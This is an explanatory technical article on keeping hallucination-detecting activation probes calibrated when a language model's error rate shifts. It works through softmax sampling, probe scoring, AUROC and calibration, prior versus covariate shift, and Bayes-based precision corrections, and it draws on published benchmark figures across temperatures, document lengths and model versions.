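# Keeping hallucination monitors calibrated when the error rate changes

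## What a hallucination monitor measures and what calibration means

Large language models sometimes produce statements that are fluent, specific and false, such as a court case that never took place, a wrong year of birth, or a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. These errors are usually called hallucinations. A hallucination monitor scores a model's answer, or each part of it, for the risk that it is false, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some monitors look facts up or compare many answers to the same question, which is slow and takes a lot of computation. Others use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, and add very little computation.

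Developers train a hallucination monitor and choose its threshold on a sample of checked answers. The base rate, which is the share of answers that are false, may be quite different once the monitor is in use, because the questions are harder, the model runs with different settings, or a newer version has replaced it. When the base rate changes, the probability that a flagged answer is false changes too, even if the monitor stays the same.

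### How a language model picks its words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with toy numbers. The model turns the text so far into vectors, one for each token position at each layer. These vectors are its hidden states. The final hidden state at the last position carries information from all the text before it, and from it the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the toy case a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

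pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. At T = 1 the four tokens have probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At T = 0.5 the probability of the most likely token rises to 87%. At T = 2 it falls to 45%, and the probability of the least likely token rises to 8%.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and setting the temperature to zero usually makes software do the same, or nearly the same. Otherwise, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the draw, top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, only the first two tokens in the toy example remain. The chosen token is added to the text before the next step, so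 one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

Raising the temperature makes a model sample less likely tokens more often, which can change how many of its answers are false. Temperature takes effect only after the model has computed its logits, so it doesn't change the hidden states of the prompt. It can affect the hidden states of the answer, because those depend on which tokens were sampled.

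### From a hidden state to a score

An activation probe is a small classifier that developers train on hidden states. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. For example, if a hidden state has only two entries, (1.0, 0.5), the weights are (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then the total is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 and the score is 0.73. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

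Training adjusts w and b so that hidden states from false answers tend to get high scores and those from correct answers tend to get low ones. The weights usually stay fixed after training, and the probe is then called a frozen probe. Raising the constant b raises all the scores without changing their order.

### A monitor for invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a monitor of this kind in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, and it is a good running example. It checks entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations) because they have clear boundaries in the text and a web search can often show whether they are correct.

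To get training data, Obeso and colleagues asked several open models fact-seeking questions and requested as many specific details as possible. The questions came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and from a set they built that was about ten times larger. The models answered at a temperature of 0.1, close to greedy decoding. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then identified the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

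The probe takes the hidden state about 95% of the way up the model's layers and scores every token. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because the error is often in only one part of the entity. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. For the same reason, the training objective starts by rewarding correct scores on single tokens and gradually shifts towards rewarding a correct maximum over each entity.

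One version is a linear probe, which does not change the language model. The other adds LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's layers, which improve detection but can also change what the model writes.

AUROC is the chance that a random false entity scores higher than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On LongFact answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the adapter version 0.90. The best of the simpler methods, which measure the model's uncertainty, reached about 0.71.

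Unlike an AUROC, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate describe a monitor's performance at a particular threshold. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of false entities that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct entities that do. With the threshold set so that 10% of correct entities raised an alarm, the adapter version caught 72% of the false ones and the linear probe caught 65%. Obeso and colleagues judged this performance too unreliable for production use.

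The results look better on TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.98. But Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and left out the difficult cases, where the model was right only some of the time. They then balanced the questions it always got right against those it always got wrong, so the base rate of one half doesn't show how often the model errs on quiz questions.

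The labels contain errors. A human annotator who checked 50 entities agreed with the automatic label in 84% of cases. In a larger check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 rephrased Wikipedia passages. Their pipeline caught 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly marked 15.8% of the untouched entities as false. If these rates held for ordinary answers, the pipeline would mark about 22% of entities as false in a text where 10% really are (0.806 × 10% + 0.158 × 90%). Such noise may preserve the ranking of entities fairly well, but it distorts an estimate of the base rate.

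### Scores from the prompt and scores from the answer

The monitor of Obeso and colleagues is an answer-reading probe, which takes as input the hidden states of tokens the model has already generated. A prompt-reading probe uses the hidden states of the question, before the model has generated any of the answer. Names for the two arrangements vary. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses the terms "to-be-generated" and "second-last-token", while *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) calls the point just before the answer "position zero".

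The two kinds of probe estimate different things. An answer-reading probe estimates whether a particular answer is right or wrong. A prompt-reading probe runs before sampling, when the model might still give any of a range of answers. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) therefore defines the prompt-reading probe's target as an error probability, which is the total probability of all incorrect answers to the prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev estimate it by sampling ten answers at a temperature of 1 and counting the wrong ones, so three wrong answers give a training target of 0.3. The more common practice is to label the prompt by its single greedy answer, which can be badly misleading because a model's most probable answer may be correct while most of the remaining probability lies on wrong ones.

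The right score for a prompt therefore depends on the temperature, even though the probe computes that score from hidden states that don't. Miftakhova and Zaytsev warn that they have not tested a probe trained at one temperature on a model running at another.

Prompt-reading probes usually rank somewhat worse because they have less information. For the model Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Miftakhova and Zaytsev found an AUROC of 0.59 for a linear probe on the prompt and 0.69 for one on the answer. Probes that learn which tokens to weight most did better, at 0.77 on the prompt and 0.83 on the answer. However, reading the answer does not always improve the ranking. Roy and colleagues found that in the same model the signal weakened slightly over the first few answer tokens, from 0.63 at position zero to 0.60 four tokens later. Mrykhin and Malykh improved their prompt-reading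 probe by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input, and it beat a plain linear probe on the finished answer in eight of nine comparisons.

A monitor that reads the prompt lets a system decline to answer or fetch documents before the model generates a bad answer. If the system can wait for the answer, it can use alternatives that need little compute, such as the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, Roy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.75 from these probabilities, against 0.67 for their best probe.

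### Good ranking, bad calibration

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 of them are false, a base rate of 20%. Two hypothetical monitors, A and B, sort the answers into the same three groups but assign different scores to those groups.

| Answers in group | False answers | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 (60%) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 60 (20%) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 20 (4%) | 0.04 | 0.20 |

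Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.825 (counting ties as half), because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor is calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match the observed frequency of false answers, so that 20% of the answers it scores at 0.2 are false. Only A is calibrated, since just 20% of the answers that B scores at 0.6 are false.

The most common summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With the scores sorted into bins, ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its actual share of errors, with larger bins given more weight. A has an ECE of 0 and B has an ECE of 0.26, although they differ only in the constant b inside the logistic function, which is 1.79 higher in B.

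The difference matters once someone sets a threshold. A score of 0.5 should mean that an answer is as likely to be false as true, so 0.5 seems a natural threshold for raising an alarm. With A, this threshold gives 200 alarms, of which 120 point to real errors, so the precision (the share of alarms that are right) is 60%. With B, it gives 500 alarms and a precision of 36%. B catches more errors, with a true-positive rate of 90% against A's 60%, but it also flags more correct answers, with a false-positive rate of 40% against A's 10%.

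Real monitors can also separate correct from incorrect answers fairly well while being poorly calibrated. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained linear probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. On new questions in the same style, AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.80 for the four language models they tested. The average ECE across these models and four writing styles was 0.341, well above 0.05, a customary limit for good calibration. Refitting the scores with a logistic curve on about a hundred labelled examples reduced it to 0.135. Half the answers were wrong in both training and testing, so a changed base rate cannot be the cause. Overfitting is more likely, because each probe had thousands of inputs and only 800 training examples.

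Probes can be well calibrated, though. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.014 for a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model, and nearly the same AUROC with an ECE of 0.024 for a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model. Across methods, neither AUROC nor calibration predicts the other. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the best-calibrated of six methods ranked fourth by AUROC.

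All these quantities also depend on the unit being counted. If an answer contains forty entities and two are invented, the error rate is 100% when counting answers and 5% when counting entities. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score always reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and that results for whole answers, passages and single claims are not directly comparable. For the same reason, a base rate should be reported with its unit.

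### Three ways the data can change

The source setting is where developers trained and calibrated a monitor, and the target setting is where it now runs. Statisticians distinguish three ways the two can differ, and examples from a clinic illustrate each one.

Every winter, a larger share of the clinic's patients has flu, but the symptoms within each group, those with flu and those without, are the same as in summer. This is called prior shift, or label shift. For a monitor, it means that the base rate of false answers changes while the class-conditional score distributions (the spread of scores among false answers and the spread among correct answers) stay the same.

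Now suppose the clinic opens a branch next to a retirement home. Its patients are older, but the risk for a person of a given age is the same as before. This is called covariate shift. For a hallucination monitor, it means that the mix of scores changes while the chance that an answer with a given score is false stays the same.

Concept shift is a change in that chance itself. When a medical society lowers the cut-off for high blood pressure, more people count as ill even though their readings stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) formally defines concept shift as a change in the link between case and label while the mix of cases stays fixed.

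A rising base rate alone does not show whether covariate shift or prior shift has happened, since the retirement home and winter both bring in more sick people. But the remedies differ. Under covariate shift, in the sense given here, a calibrated score stays calibrated. Under prior shift it generally cannot, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, because the same cough is more likely to mean flu in January than in July. Monitor B's scores, for example, are wrong only because the base rate is 20%. They would be exactly right if 60% of the answers were false and each class were still distributed across the three groups in the same proportions.

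A team in that position still has its monitor, its old test results and a steady supply of new scores, but the base rate has changed and it has no labels for the new answers. The question is what the team can repair without them.

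## How much error rates move with temperature, task and model version

How much the team has to repair depends on how far the base rate has moved. In published tests, changing the sampling temperature usually changes the error rate by a few percentage points at most, while longer documents, a new subject or a different language model can change it by tens of points. A new version of the same model can cause a small or a large change. Published hallucination rates for new versions are a poor guide to the size of that change, because many of them measure something other than a monitor's base rate.

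### Why temperature can push the error rate either way

In the toy example of the previous section, a model chose among four tokens with probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2% at a temperature of 1. Suppose this token decides whether the answer is true, as the last digits of a year might, and the most probable token is the right one. Greedy decoding then never makes a mistake, while sampling gives a wrong answer 36% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 55% at a temperature of 2.

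If the second token is the right one, greedy decoding is always wrong, while sampling picks the right token 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 25% at a temperature of 2.

The overall effect depends on how often each case occurs. Let a be the share of questions where the top token is right, and suppose the second token is right in all the others. The error rates are then:

greedy decoding: 1 − a

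temperature 1: 0.36a + 0.80(1 − a)

For a model that is usually right (a = 80%), the higher temperature raises the error rate from 20% to 45%. For a model that is usually wrong (a = 20%), it lowers the error rate from 80% to 71%. The error rate stays the same when a is about 36%.

Changes this large occur only when probabilities are as spread out as those in the example. When a model puts 99% of the probability on one answer, sampling at a temperature of 1 changes only one answer in a hundred, whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. A low temperature therefore does not cure hallucinations. It makes answers more repeatable, but *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that it cannot prevent errors caused by missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model's parameters.

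In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) measured how raising the temperature turns right answers into wrong ones. For each of five models and three question sets, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at a temperature of 0. They then sampled ten answers to each question at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose in every model and question set, and the smaller Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. Because every question started with a correct answer, the experiment could not detect cases where sampling turns a wrong answer into a right one.

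Greedy decoding can also get stuck in loops. If a model starts repeating itself, the repeated text can become the most probable continuation, which greedy decoding always picks. Sampling sometimes picks a different token and breaks the loop. Whether loops raise the base rate depends on whether a team counts answers or entities. A team that counts answers may discard a response that never ends, but in a count of entities, one loop that repeats an invented name can add hundreds of errors.

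### Temperature in a test of 35 models

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models at four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). The models had 1 billion to 480 billion parameters and answered questions about documents in their prompts. The documents filled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, though only 11 models could take the longest prompts. Each model ran eight times at each temperature, and the experiment used 172 billion tokens in total.

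Roig filled a database with made-up facts and generated the documents from it with templates, so a program could check every answer against the database without a human or an AI judge. Some questions needed a fact from one document, and others needed facts from several. The rest were trap questions about things that appear in none of the documents or details that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model got wrong, typically by making up an answer.

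Roig compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%), but fabrication was lowest at a higher temperature in 48 (53%). Roig concludes from the fabrication result that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the comparison sets one temperature against three. If all four differed only by chance, one of the three higher temperatures would come out best about 75% of the time. A figure of 53% is therefore no evidence that raising the temperature tends to reduce fabrication, though it does show that 0 is not always the safest temperature.

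Changing the temperature usually had little effect on accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points. The gap was 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B, so large models can also be sensitive to temperature. With 200,000 tokens, most gaps were under 2 points.

Some of the variation in error rates is noise. At a temperature of 0, the same model's overall accuracy differed by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points between two makes of chip. The fabrication rate of one Qwen3 model differed by 2.4 points between two servers with the same chips.

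A small change in percentage points can be a large relative change. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 7.7% of trap questions at a temperature of 0 and 9.8% at a temperature of 1. That increase of about two points means about a quarter more fabricated answers.

Temperature affected looping much more, at least with long documents. Llama 3.1 8B, given 128,000 tokens, failed to finish 14% of its responses at temperature 0, but 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rate fell from 2.6% to 0.05%. At 32,000 tokens, most models hardly ever looped at any temperature.

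Other tests also found that temperature had small effects, with occasional exceptions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 950 deliberately difficult conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the average hallucination rate went from 77.1% to 77.5% for GLM-4.7 and from 60.0% to 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Rates within single subjects changed more. GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions was 64.6% at a temperature of 0.6 and 69.4% at 1, but each subject had only 100 starting questions, so part of that difference is probably chance.

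In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' factual alignment scores changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1, but Falcon-7B's score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, and a detector found fewer errors at a temperature of 1 (45) than at 0 (62). The number of errors varied so much between documents that this may not be a real decrease.

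Some teams cannot freely choose the temperature. Fan and colleagues could not set it for the GPT models they tested, and they kept Gemini 3 at 1.0 because Google warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

### Longer documents, other subjects, other models

Document length had a much larger effect in Roig's study. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 7% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000, even at the best temperature for each length. GLM 4.6 is an extreme case; over the same range, the rate for Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B rose only from 7% to 10%.

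The lowest fabrication rate a model achieved at any temperature was higher at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 for 19 of 26 models and lower for the other seven. The median change was about +4 points. All 11 models that also ran at 200,000 tokens fabricated more there than at 32,000, with a median rise of about 10 points.

The choice of model affected fabrication rates most. At 32,000 tokens and each model's best temperature, rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, with a median of about 25%. Model size explained only part of the range. Llama 3.1 70B had a higher rate than Llama 3.1 8B.

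These figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use, where most questions are not traps. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, also designed the test method, and the study covers only English documents and open-weight models. The changes in the rates are therefore more useful than the rates themselves.

The base rate can change while the model stays the same, as the results for the two types of question show. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of single-document questions correctly but was wrong on 53% of trap questions, which have no answer in the documents. If 5% of users' questions are unanswerable, and every failure on the others counts as a false answer, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 53% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 12%. If 30% are unanswerable, the error rate rises to about 23%.

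Changing the subject can have an even larger effect. In *HalluHard*, models had to cite sources for their claims. A language model judge searched the web and marked a claim as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 45% of its claims on legal questions, 84% on research questions and 86% on medical guidelines.

Fan and colleagues counted whole responses instead of claims for coding, so the coding rates are not comparable with the other three. GPT-5 made up packages, functions or arguments in 29% of its responses about Python and 63% of those about Scala, a less common language. In *HalluScan*, error rates range from 2.5% in one domain to 93% in another.

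On the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise from the first response in a conversation to the third, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first response to a research question reappeared in later responses. In coding the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### New versions, with and without thinking

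*HalluHard* also tests successive model versions on the same questions. Many recent models can work through a problem in a long intermediate text before answering, which developers call thinking or reasoning. The table gives average hallucination rates for OpenAI and DeepSeek models from the second half of 2025.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% |
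| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% |

GPT-5.2's error rate was 13 points lower than GPT-5's without thinking and 11 points lower with it. Thinking lowered the rate by 7 points in GPT-5 and 5 points in GPT-5.2, but made no real difference for DeepSeek.

More thinking did not always lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46% of its claims without thinking, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium effort and 26% at high effort. Thinking also made answers longer and added claims, so the number of false claims per answer can fall by a smaller proportion than the rate.

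Access to web search had a larger effect than thinking. It reduced the average hallucination rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking, and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Adding a search tool to a system may therefore change the base rate more than installing a new model version.

### Accuracy and willingness to answer

An error rate can fall because a model answers more questions correctly or because it more often declines to answer. To separate the two, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) developed *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models answer factual questions from memory and may decline to answer.

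Let c be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and w the share it answers wrongly. The remaining questions are those it declines or answers only in part. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, reports c as accuracy, along with two other figures:

hallucination rate = w / (1 − c)

net score = 100 × (c − w)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A monitor's base rate covers only the answers that the model actually gives. Leaving partial answers aside, it is:

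base rate = w / (c + w)

The published hallucination rate can differ greatly from the base rate, which is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. The hallucination rate counts only questions the model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. The share of all questions answered wrongly, w, was therefore 0.636 × 34.6%, or 22.0%, for Fable 5 and 0.726 × 32.8%, or 23.8%, for Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate rose by nine points, but the base rate rose only from 25% to 26%, because Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly and declined less often, and the effects of these two changes nearly cancelled out.

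The opposite happened between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In early 2026 Artificial Analysis gave them almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but net scores of 16 and 33. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, which fell from 40% to 22%. The base rate, which counts only the questions a model tried to answer, fell by about 13 points, almost entirely because the newer model declined more questions.

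| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Base rate among given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |

The last row comes from the current edition, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. But easier questions cannot explain why Fable 5.2 did better, because that edition left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 declined to answer about as often as Fable 5.1, and its base rate was half as high because it answered more questions correctly.

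GPT models also improved sharply. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5, which gives a base rate of 39%. By September, it had measured a net score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy ranked below the top three, the lowest of which was 65%, so its base rate was at most about 24%.

A model can get a low hallucination rate on this benchmark without knowing much, by declining nearly every question it cannot answer. Two of the three lowest rates in the current edition belong to versions of Gemini 4, at 4%, but the third belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that scores better overall can also have a higher hallucination rate. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

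Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, confirms that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 on the public questions of *AA-Omniscience*. Mythos 5.1 gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

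The levels, however, depend on how the test is set up. Anthropic measured a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1, while Artificial Analysis measured 43 for Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. Fable's safeguards route some questions to older models, which may explain part of the gap.

Thinking can also change how often a model declines to answer. Fan and colleagues asked several models short questions about obscure or invented facts. GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with thinking on, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Such a change affects both the number of false answers and the mix of answers a monitor scores. When a more cautious model declines instead of guessing, the monitor no longer sees those guesses, which may have been the easiest errors to detect.

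### Typical sizes of change

The figures below come from tests with different questions and units, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. All changes are in percentage points.

| What changes | Typical change in the error rate | Measured on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, between 0 and 1 | About 2 between best and worst setting, up to 9 | All document questions, 32,000 tokens | Roig |
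| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Less than 1 on average | Claims and coding responses | Fan and colleagues |
| Documents, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens | Median +4, range −19 to +14 | Trap questions | Roig |
| Documents, from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens | Median +10, range +1 to +62 | Trap questions | Roig |
| Subject, from law to medical guidelines | +41 for Claude Opus 4.5 | Claims | Fan and colleagues |
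| Thinking switched on | −7 to +1 | Claims and coding responses | Fan and colleagues |
| Web search switched on | −16 to −30 | Claims and coding responses | Fan and colleagues |
| New version, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | −11 to −13 | Claims and coding responses | Fan and colleagues |
| New version, Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | +1 | Answers given from memory | Artificial Analysis |
| New version, Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | −13 | Answers given from memory | Artificial Analysis |
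| A different model | Up to 77 between best and worst | Trap questions, 32,000 tokens | Roig |

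## What a new base rate does to precision and to the right threshold

Under pure prior shift, false answers and correct answers each keep the same distribution of scores, so a new base rate doesn't change the true-positive or false-positive rate at any given threshold. A team that knows the new base rate can then calculate the new precision, and the new probability that an answer with a given score is false, without checking any new answers.

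### Fewer errors, more false alarms for each one caught

Let π be the base rate, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. A share π × TPR of all answers are false and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are correct and raise one anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The adapter version of Obeso and colleagues' probe caught 72% of false entities at a false-positive rate of 10%. If both rates stay fixed, 10,000 entities would give the following results.

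| Base rate | False entities caught | False entities missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,160 | 840 | 700 | 76% |
| 5% | 360 | 140 | 950 | 27% |
| 2% | 144 | 56 | 980 | 13% |

At a base rate of 2%, about seven in eight alarms flag a correct entity. But the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence that an entity is correct when the base rate is low. Among entities with no alarm, the share of false ones falls from 12% at the highest base rate in the table to 0.6% at the lowest.

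The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The odds that an alarm is right are the odds of the base rate multiplied by TPR / FPR, which is 7.2 for this probe. At a base rate of 5%, that gives odds of 7.2 / 19 = 0.38, or a probability of 27%.

When errors are rare, even a small change in the base rate can noticeably change precision. A model's error rate typically differs by two percentage points between its best and worst temperatures. An increase from 5% to 7% would raise the probe's precision from 27% to 35%, while an increase from 30% to 32% would raise it only from 76% to 77%.

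A language model that makes fewer errors also makes the same monitor less precise. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the base rate was about 26% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 13% for Fable 5.2. For a monitor with the rates above, that improvement would lower precision from 72% to 52%, and users might wrongly conclude that the monitor had broken.

### Precision on a benchmark and precision in use

Benchmarks usually contain far more errors than ordinary data. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well twelve language models and a simple lookup of DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, can check whether bibliography entries are genuine. These tools don't read activations, but the same formula applies to them.

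In the main test set, 54% of the 1,119 entries were hallucinated. GPT-5.1 flagged 84% of those and 41% of the genuine entries, for a precision of 71%. Kim and colleagues consider a base rate of 2% realistic for papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, the formula gives GPT-5.1 a precision of 4.0%, or 24 false alarms for every hallucinated entry it catches.

The other tools' precision ranged from 2.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed more than half of the hallucinated entries. The DOI lookup had the lowest false-positive rate, 4.3%, but it caught so few hallucinated entries (22%) that its precision was only 9.4%. The ranking by precision depends on TPR / FPR, so it is the same at every base rate.

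Kim and colleagues calculated these precisions rather than measuring them on data with 2% errors. The figures hold only if a tool's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, and other results in *HALLMARK* suggest they may not. On papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data, GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of the genuine entries. With its true-positive rate of 96% on those papers, its precision at a 2% base rate would fall to 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, although the entries, prompt and model name were the same.

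Checking the formula directly requires data that show whether each alarm was correct. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, used such data from finance. Their detector looks for sudden price moves around the times when economic announcements may come out, and official records show whether there was an announcement. They ran the detector on three sets of days.

| Days | Number | Share with an announcement | Measured precision |
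|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled meetings of the US Federal Reserve | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Averaging the precision on meeting days and first Fridays would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the mid-month days, about five times the true figure. The formula gave 17.7%, but this was only partly a forecast because Huang and colleagues used the true-positive rate from the mid-month days.

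Their counts allow a stricter test. On first Fridays, the detector flagged 111 of the 164 days with an announcement and 11 of the 36 without one, for a true-positive rate of 68% and a false-positive rate of 31%. At a base rate of 10.5%, those rates predict a precision of 21%, or 26% with the 90% true-positive rate from the Federal Reserve days. Both predictions are higher than the observed precision, but much closer to it than 95.5% is. A false-positive rate can't be calculated from the Federal Reserve days because all of them had an announcement, which also means any detector would have had perfect precision on them.

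### What an old score means at a new base rate

Precision describes all alarms together. To correct the score of a single answer, start from Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds that an answer with score s is false are

odds(false | s) = π / (1 − π) × f₁(s) / f₀(s)

where f₁(s) is how common the score s is among false answers and f₀(s) is how common it is among correct ones. Under prior shift, f₁ and f₀ stay the same. If π′ is the new base rate, dividing the new odds by the old ones cancels them out:

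new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

*Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019) gives a formula for adjusting probabilities when the class shares change, for any number of classes. The formula multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for two classes.

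Monitor A from the earlier example was calibrated at a base rate of 20%. If the base rate falls to 5%, the base-rate odds fall from 1/4 to 1/19, which multiplies all the odds by about 0.21.

| Old score | Old odds | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.053 | 5% |
| 0.04 | 0.042 | 0.0088 | 0.9% |

Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are now false and 950 correct. The top group still contains 60% of the false answers (30) and 10% of the correct ones (95), so 30 of its 125 answers, or 24%, are false.

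In a probe with a logistic output, multiplying the odds by a factor is the same as adding the factor's logarithm to the constant b. Here that means lowering b by 1.56, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The correction assumes that the scores were calibrated in the source setting. If a probe is overconfident for another reason, such as overfitting, the corrected probabilities will also be wrong.

### Base rates that come from training

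The π in the formula should be the base rate implicit in the scores. This rate can differ from the share of false answers in the source setting, because developers often deliberately change the class balance of the training data. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), many medical scoring rules learn from data in which the classes are more balanced than in actual use.

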